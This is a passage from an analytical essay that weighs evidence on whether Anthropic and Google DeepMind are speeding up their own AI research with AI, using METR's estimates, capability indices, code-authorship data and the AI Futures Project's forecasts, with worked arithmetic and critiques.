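Sceptics mostly accepted the figures but disputed what they meant. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, but was not "a great leap". He thought progress might or might not speed up. His reading of the code figures is fair, though the rise from 3 to 52 times on a fixed task is harder to dismiss. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called the talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train".

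Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that nobody had audited the figures. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic had filed to sell shares the week before. Other developers were more receptive. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory to study it. Their agreement adds little evidence, since they stand to gain from the same expectations.

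Some supporters drew stronger conclusions from the evidence than Anthropic did. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein took the 52-fold result to mean that Claude's own code ran 52 times faster than it had eleven months earlier. Anthropic had measured how much Claude could speed up a small training program, and warned readers not to rely on the size of the number.

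### How Anthropic tests for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. In practice, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

For the April system card, Anthropic measured the pace of progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. If scores rose 10 points a year on the first line and 20 on the second, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide partly because the later line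 rests on only a few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, and credited the gains to human researchers. It also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. The test also lags, because the scores up to Mythos Preview reflect the help that earlier models gave in building it. Mythos Preview's own contribution could appear only in the scores of later models.

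Anthropic also estimated how much a fourfold uplift would speed up progress. It put the gain below 2 times, because researchers need compute as well as ideas, and thought that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times larger. A simple formula shows what this implies. With compute held fixed, let progress be proportional to researchers' output raised to a power *e*. If a 40-fold uplift doubles progress, then

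*e* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. On these assumptions, staff could be producing four times as much while the models improved only 30% faster.

In August, Anthropic again judged that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research and was not slowing its development broadly.

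A newer test, CoBench, measures how close Claude is to replacing staff. A model is placed at a past moment in Anthropic's systems, with the code, logs and internal messages of the time, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Because newer models do not always score higher, as Mythos 5 shows, the test is a noisy guide to how fast Claude is approaching that level.

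By September, Anthropic had come to see Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. It also believed that using AI had been key to maintaining its current rate of progress. This raises a possibility that isn't among the essay's three futures, that AI does more and more of the research while the pace stays about the same.

### METR's estimate from inside the company

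METR reached a different conclusion in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's model improvement, measured on the company's own index, had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

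The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

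If 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The ends of METR's interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls inside the range. A 1.7-fold increase in pace is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April estimate. With *e* at 0.19, AI could multiply the pace by 1.7 only if it made researchers more than 15 times as productive. More likely, progress depends more strongly on researchers' output than Anthropic assumed, or METR has overestimated AI's contribution.

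Anthropic's private estimate was closer to a twofold speed-up than its public statement suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

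Outsiders cannot settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR it made them to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

Future models will help to show whether Anthropic's progress has sped up for good or made a one-time jump. METR estimates that in the year from October 2025, the company made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If that was a one-time jump, the next year should bring only one more year's worth, and the average pace over the two years would be about 1.5 times the old one. If the acceleration lasts, the average will stay near twice the old pace. The scores published by September are too close together to distinguish the two cases. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with confidence intervals nine to eleven points wide.

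## Google DeepMind's measurement of its own research speed

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI was writing most of its production code without significantly speeding up the lab's progress. Less than seven weeks later, the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI can do much of the work of building models without making them improve faster. The October finding is better evidence about the speed of progress, but it came too early to show the full effect of the AI agents the lab adopted during 2026.

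### A steady line and one model above it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a 217-page assessment of the risks of the lab's flagship model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where end-to-end means the whole process from an idea to a finished model. It also found that some parts of the process were becoming automated, with people still involved. The lab treats research automation as a safety question and covers it in the report's chapter on loss of control. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's overall approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on Google's blog on 13 October.

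The lab tracks its pace with a General Capability Index, which reportedly combines results from 123 models on 92 benchmarks. It is the same kind of measure as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index had risen by about 0.1 points a month for two years, and Argon scored above that trend. The index is most useful for showing whether its slope has changed, because the size of a point is arbitrary and a straight line need not mean constant progress on other scales.

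A small change in pace would be hard to detect. At 0.1 points a month, the index gains 2.4 points in two years. If the pace had doubled six months before the end of that period, the newest models would score 0.6 points above the old line, equal to half a year of ordinary progress, and the lab would probably have noticed. If the pace had risen by only 20% at that point, they would score 0.12 points above the line, or about five weeks of progress. Companies move release dates by more than that for many reasons, so the finding is good evidence against a large and lasting speed-up but weak evidence against a modest one.

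Google DeepMind attributed Argon's position above the line to more compute and organisational investment rather than to acceleration, Decrypt reported. This is plausible, because a developer can jump above its trend once by training a model with unusually large resources, even if its researchers are finding improvements no faster than before. To keep rising faster than the old trend, it would have to keep increasing those resources faster than before.

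Some of the jump may also have been recovery from earlier problems. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. In *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, the firm blamed poor allocation of compute and the departure of many reinforcement learning staff, and put the lab's odds of catching up at zero. The forecast was badly wrong, but if the diagnosis was right, Google could gain a lot by fixing known problems.

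Independent tests confirm that Argon was a big step for Google. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on a different index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That was Google's last model above its smaller Flash class, released more than seven months earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash had already gained 11 of those 23 points, so the jump was less sudden than a comparison with the older Pro model alone suggests. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score may have come from using more compute on each answer.

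Compute and research automation partly overlap as explanations, since AI can find ways to save compute. Google's best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini writes code, an automatic test scores it, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide and made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken only about 5% of training time.

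A 1% saving is worth a lot of money when a model costs billions to develop, but it is small next to the usual rate of progress. Halving the compute needed for training takes 69 successive 1% savings. At the eight-month halving time that Hobbs and colleagues cite, ordinary research was delivering the equivalent of two such savings a week. AI would have to make dozens of discoveries of this size to change the trend.

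### How much of the coding AI does alone

AI produced more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had more than doubled since April. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, and the share that didn't had reportedly grown from 7.5% in April to about 12%.

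| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes with heavy AI involvement | 44% | 91% |
| Code changes with little human steering | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 17% | 13% |

If every change that needed little steering also had heavy AI involvement, the last row gives the share of AI's work that it did nearly alone, and that share fell. Engineers began using AI for new kinds of work faster than it became able to do that work unaided. The agents did not necessarily get worse, because engineers probably gave them the easiest changes first.

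Two data points are too few to predict when AI will make most changes alone. The share of changes AI makes with little steering would reach half in spring 2030 if it kept rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, or around the end of 2027 if it kept growing by the same proportion.

The share of changes that need steering is also a poor measure of how much time AI saves. The 88% includes changes that once took a day and now take two short corrections, as well as changes where a person rewrites most of the code. If the changes that need no steering take people no time, and each of the others takes half as long as before, coding as a whole becomes 2.3 times as fast. If each of the others takes a tenth as long, coding becomes 11 times as fast. But if coding is a third of the work of building a model, the whole process becomes only 1.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.4 times in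 the second. Either gain would be hard to detect on the lab's index within six months, particularly if compute shortages offset some of it.

This helps explain how AI could write three quarters of the code without a significant acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see AI's growing role in the labs as evidence that full research automation is coming, potentially followed by rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The jump from 44% to 91% is compatible with both views, because a very good tool could spread that quickly. A sharp rise in the share of changes that need little steering would favour the first view, but a rise of 4.4 points is too small to decide between them.

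### Does Kavukcuoglu contradict the report?

Kavukcuoglu replaced co-founder Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the leap in capabilities and the faster releases to self-improvement. Some online posts concluded that the lab had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary and never appears in a quote from Kavukcuoglu, and that the interview gives no figure for how much the technique helped.

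He had explained what he meant more fully on the lab's podcast ten days earlier. According to DeepTech, he described model development as a loop in which researchers explore data, architectures and algorithms, form hypotheses, run experiments, and train and select candidate models. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI completes the whole loop and starts again with the model it just built. Google had not achieved this, but agents controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models. Schock (2026) adds in *Deepmind* that the agents planned experiments and evaluated the results themselves. The lab was still far from a complete loop and did not disclose how much compute the agents controlled, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

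The looser meaning of "recursive self-improvement" removes most of the contradiction. By Anthropic's strict definition, Google did not have it in either October or November. Its AI helped with parts of the work, as the October report also found.

Kavukcuoglu still gave this help a lot of credit for the lab's gains, whereas the report found no significant speed-up. These claims are also compatible, because AI can contribute a lot without changing the pace. Suppose a lab's researchers used to produce 10 units of improvement a year, but would now produce only 7 on their own because good ideas are harder to find and some of the best people have left. If AI adds the other 3, it accounts for 30% of the progress, but the pace is the same. Anthropic had come to a similar view of its own research by September. Google lost several well-known researchers in the summer, including Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer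 and Oriol Vinyals, but there is no evidence that AI made up for their departure.

The statements also cover different periods. The report's coding data end in September, while by the time of the interview Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, called Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Four releases in just over five weeks are a poor measure of how quickly research is advancing, because one research advance can lead to several releases. Neon is a mid-range model that combines good performance with a low price, and is not Google's most capable. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has described how the company uses large models to train smaller, cheaper ones.

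Kavukcuoglu gave Morris a second explanation, closer to the report's. He said the lab had chosen its investments six or seven months earlier and that they had succeeded one by one, so it had not become good overnight. That places the decisions in the spring of 2026, when AI was heavily involved in roughly half as many code changes as in September. Agents may have helped to carry out the plans, but by this account much of the credit belongs to people's choices.

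The delay between research and results also weakens the October finding. Kavukcuoglu says each generation of Gemini has at least a year of research behind it. If so, much of the work on Argon dates from before the lab used agents heavily, and the spread of agents between April and September should mainly affect the models of 2027. The index could have stayed on its previous trend in October even if research had already begun to speed up.

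Each statement also suited its setting. Reporting rapid automated research in a safety report could oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a model, so the lab had some reason to be slow to draw that conclusion from ambiguous evidence. In the Financial Times, Kavukcuoglu was addressing investors, among others. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, and in October investors had cut its market value by half a trillion dollars in one day because of such plans. He had good reason to present the lab as speeding up, and told the newspaper he was "100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier".

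The report deserves more weight on pace because it compares a measured rate with an earlier one. Updating the index through 2027 would be a better test than another interview. The lab could also measure the agents' contribution directly by giving agents and researchers equal compute for the same problem and comparing what they find.

### When the lab's leaders expect AGI

Hassabis no longer runs the lab day to day. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu says his priorities have moved away from frontier language models. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Since August 2025, his range has moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029.

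He reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses "Minimal AGI" for a lower standard, roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. On 25 November he put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

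Neither forecast requires progress to accelerate. At 0.1 points a month, the lab's index would rise by 2.4 to 3.6 points in the two to three years Hassabis expects, compared with 2.4 in the past two. It would rise by only 1.3 points by the end of 2027, so Legg's forecast is consistent with steady progress if just over half of the last two years' gains would be enough to reach Minimal AGI. If much larger gains are needed, progress would have to accelerate to meet that date.

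The index cannot show how far away AGI is, because nobody has said what level on it would count as AGI. Kavukcuoglu says there will never be an AGI benchmark. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu would judge whether AGI has arrived by whether people trust AI products to make decisions for them. He also thinks an AI that solves very hard mathematics problems but can't book a restaurant table is not yet general. By his standard, AGI could arrive years after the dates that Hassabis and Legg give, even if all three agreed about how fast models were improving.

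### Routes to faster progress

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, a paper on what might follow AGI. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people's abilities. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the lab's institute, Genewein (2026) names four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up models and data, shifts to new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. All four could also speed up progress before AGI, and each has its own obstacle.

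Scaling is the best-supported route, since the lab credits compute for part of Argon's gain. Its main obstacle is money, because investors can quickly become nervous about the cost, as they did when Alphabet's shares fell in October.

New paradigms are much harder to plan for. Kavukcuoglu says that Gemini's architecture has changed in the past six months and will probably be quite different in five years, but people have made these changes. On the podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry compared today's agents to climbers who are good at getting further up one mountain, and asked whether they could find a higher one. The switch from recurrent neural networks, which read text one step at a time, to the transformer was that kind of discovery. Kavukcuoglu thinks AI could make such a discovery but has not yet seen it happen. If AI can only improve existing designs, its contribution may shrink as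 the easy improvements run out.

Agents can already divide work between them. In Google's coding product Antigravity, Carbon can plan the work and review the code while the cheaper Hydrogen writes and tests it. Google says this uses 24% less of a customer's allowance and finishes tasks 19% faster. These savings are useful, but they don't show that a team of agents can do what no single agent can.

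Recursive self-improvement has the widest range of possible outcomes. Kavukcuoglu doesn't know whether it will keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns. He says that even if a lab could press a button to produce Gemini 13, people would still have to decide what they wanted it to do. He also says Google will never give up human oversight completely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. This self-imposed limit could become a bottleneck.

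The four routes can reinforce one another, so even if research automation alone does not accelerate progress, that is not a strong reason to expect progress to stay steady. If each route raised the pace by 20%, together they would double it.

### What the result says about other labs

METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, so the two labs seem to have had very different years. Part of the difference could be timing. By autumn, AI was writing roughly the same share of Google's code as it had been writing of Anthropic's in May. If Google was about half a year behind in using AI, its October result would resemble Anthropic's in April, when Anthropic also found that its pace had not doubled.

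Google also had weaker tools for part of that time. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reports that the company had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI before Gemini 4's release. Assuming Google's researchers worked mainly with Gemini, they got less help from their agents than researchers at those companies did.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, though. DeepTech reports that at OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Google's share of code changes made with little human steering was growing at a rate that would double it in seven and a half months. The two measures cover different work, so their levels are not comparable, but agents seem to have been gaining independence about equally fast at both companies.

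Google's result weakens one common argument for acceleration. If AI can write three quarters of a lab's code while the lab's progress stays on the same trend, the share of code that AI writes is not enough to show that any lab is speeding up. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't depend on that argument, because it is based on the slope of a capability index.

One null result should change people's minds only a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has sped up progress at one of Google's rivals by at least half. If it has, Google might still find no significant speed-up in its own research 70% of the time, because it was behind that rival. If it hasn't, Google would find none perhaps 95% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the null result lowers the 50% to 42%.

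Google's Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, which Google DeepMind attributes mostly to compute and investment. This return to the frontier may be as informative as Google's index. If AI had given Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage that compounded, a lab that had fallen behind should have found it increasingly hard to catch up. Any advantage these rivals had gained from automated research was still small enough for Google's resources to overcome.

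## The AI Futures Project's forecast of acceleration and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made the most detailed public case for acceleration. On 10 November 2026 its forecasters announced that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before prompted the forecast. To turn that estimate into a date, the forecasters need a model of how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. Their critics dispute both the estimate and the model.

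### A scenario set in 2027

The group became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described how superhuman AI might arrive. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The company races ahead in one ending and, in the other, called "slowdown", holds back to make its AI safer.

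The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date was more likely than not. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was 2028, and some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile, but many readers took it as a plain prediction for 2027.

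### How the model works

The forecasters use four milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
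| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project models AI progress as a feedback loop. Better AI writes code faster, so a lab can run more experiments. It also has better research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. Both make software improve faster, which produces better AI. Every experiment needs compute, so a shortage of it soon limits the gains from faster coding. Better taste matters most in the later stages because it gets more out of each experiment.

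The forecasters express the effect as a multiplier on the pace of progress. With a multiplier of 1.7, a lab makes as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make in about 20 months.

The AI Futures Project first forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating time horizons. A serious weakness of this method is that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the project's model. One of those 33, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could by itself move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

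In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one based on company revenue and the other, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

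The table shows what happens when one of these estimates changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The threshold is 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the threshold but heavily on current uplift, which is very hard to measure. The doubling time also comes largely from self-reports. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

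The three forecasters used the same model but disagreed widely. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2070.

### When does progress feed on itself?

A simple equation shows what the loop needs in order to keep accelerating. Let *A* be the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, and let *R* be research effort. Software grows, in percentage terms, at the rate

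*c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

Suppose AI does all the research and *R* rises in step with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ exceeds β and slows down if it falls short. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of eight months, close to the historical rate, the results are:

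| β | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8, 7.0, 6.1 | 46 months |
| 1.0 | 8, 8, 8 | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 8, 9.2, 10.6 | 161 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With β at 0.8, the formula reaches infinity after 62 months, so it must break down before then.

A large burst of progress is possible even if λ doesn't exceed β. If fully automated research began ten times as fast as human research, all the times in the table would shrink to a tenth. Even in the slowest case, the thousandfold improvement would take only 16 months, because progress would start very fast, though it would slow throughout that period.

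Published estimates of the ratio λ/β fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. If the ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

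Ideas can get much harder to find without the ratio falling below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that keeping up the growth in chip density took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of effort over four decades in which density doubled about 21 times, which implies a ratio of about 5. AI software may be very different from chips, but the example shows that the need for more research effort doesn't by itself refute the forecast.

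### The November update

After *AI 2027*, the project's forecast dates moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to help less before that point. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

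The change in November was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

Their largest reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had been rising about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues derived a multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. The multiplier was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

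They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the full model with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research that Claude leads | Late 2027 |
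| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates means less than it seems to, because most of the methods use evidence from Anthropic, much of it from the company's own staff. The fourth method's date also depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve reaches 99% around June 2027. Neither curve shows when Claude would do the work better than the world's best researchers, as the milestone requires.

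The February date deserves the least confidence. The forecasters obtained it by discarding all the runs that had failed to predict the observed speed-up. This left a small and unusual part of a model that had just been badly wrong, for reasons they could not establish. In the typical surviving run, AI matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That may overstate AI's ability, because METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 that month found it below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgement. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May, which better fits their view of the recent past, the predicted dates moved later.

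The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's figure for Anthropic's total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A forecaster who considered a multiplier of 1.7 very unlikely before seeing a noisy measurement of 1.7 should usually conclude that the true figure is somewhat lower. If METR's alternative estimate of 1.4 for the total speed-up is right and AI caused 80% of it, the multiplier is about 1.3.

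All the dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, even though the forecasters are urging companies and governments to bring one about. Someone might give a Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance would then be 56%. The forecast will have been wrong if the milestone fails to arrive while companies are going as fast as they can, but not if it fails to arrive because they held back.

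### Doubts about the speed-up

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but later decided that people were overreacting. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave no extra help.

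Tadepalli also doubts the reports of very high uplift. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported uplifts of up to 12 in October. In the same model, an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, and the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

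Multiplying the two effects gives a speed-up of just under 1.4. That matches METR's estimate when it included other developers' models but is well below the main estimate of 1.9. The OpenAI survey measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out part of AI's contribution. Tadepalli's calculation weakens the case for 1.7, but it doesn't show that AI's effect is small.

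Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Experiments need compute

The feedback equation treats research effort as if it were all labour. But a lab also needs chips to run experiments, and more artificial researchers don't create more chips. To include this, let research effort be

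*R* = *L*^*a* · *K*^(1−*a*),

where *L* is labour, *K* is compute for experiments and *a* is the weight of labour. If compute stays fixed while AI labour rises in step with *A*, progress accelerates only if *a*λ exceeds β.

This test is much harder to pass. With λ/β at 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's range, the weight of labour has to exceed 0.83. If labour and compute count equally and λ is 1, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before. Anthropic estimated in April that researchers would have to produce 40 times as much to double the pace of progress. That estimate is even less favourable to acceleration. It corresponds to an *a*λ of about 0.19, so progress would keep accelerating only if improvements barely got harder to find.

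Even this formula may overstate how much extra labour helps, because it lets labour replace compute without limit. If each experiment needs a minimum amount of compute, extra labour stops helping once every chip is busy with a well-chosen experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace compute, using data from four AI labs for 2014 to 2024. In their main specification it readily could, but the result reversed when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data can't settle the question, because they cover only four companies and predate AI systems that are capable researchers.

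The forecasters reply that better researchers need less compute. They argue, according to a wiki page titled *AI 2027*, that about half of AI's gains since 2020 came from better algorithms, so overall progress would still be five times as fast if algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute stopped growing. The arithmetic is right, but a shortage of compute might prevent the tenfold improvement it assumes. Their emphasis on research taste is a better answer. If nine in ten of a lab's experiments are useless, avoiding them in effect gives the lab ten times as much compute for the rest. But that gain stops once the lab has cut all its useless experiments.

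Labs' compute will grow, because companies are still building data centres quickly, but the case where it stays fixed shows whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. If it can't, progress could still be fast, though its speed would depend on how quickly companies could add chips.

### Erdil's doubts

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not.

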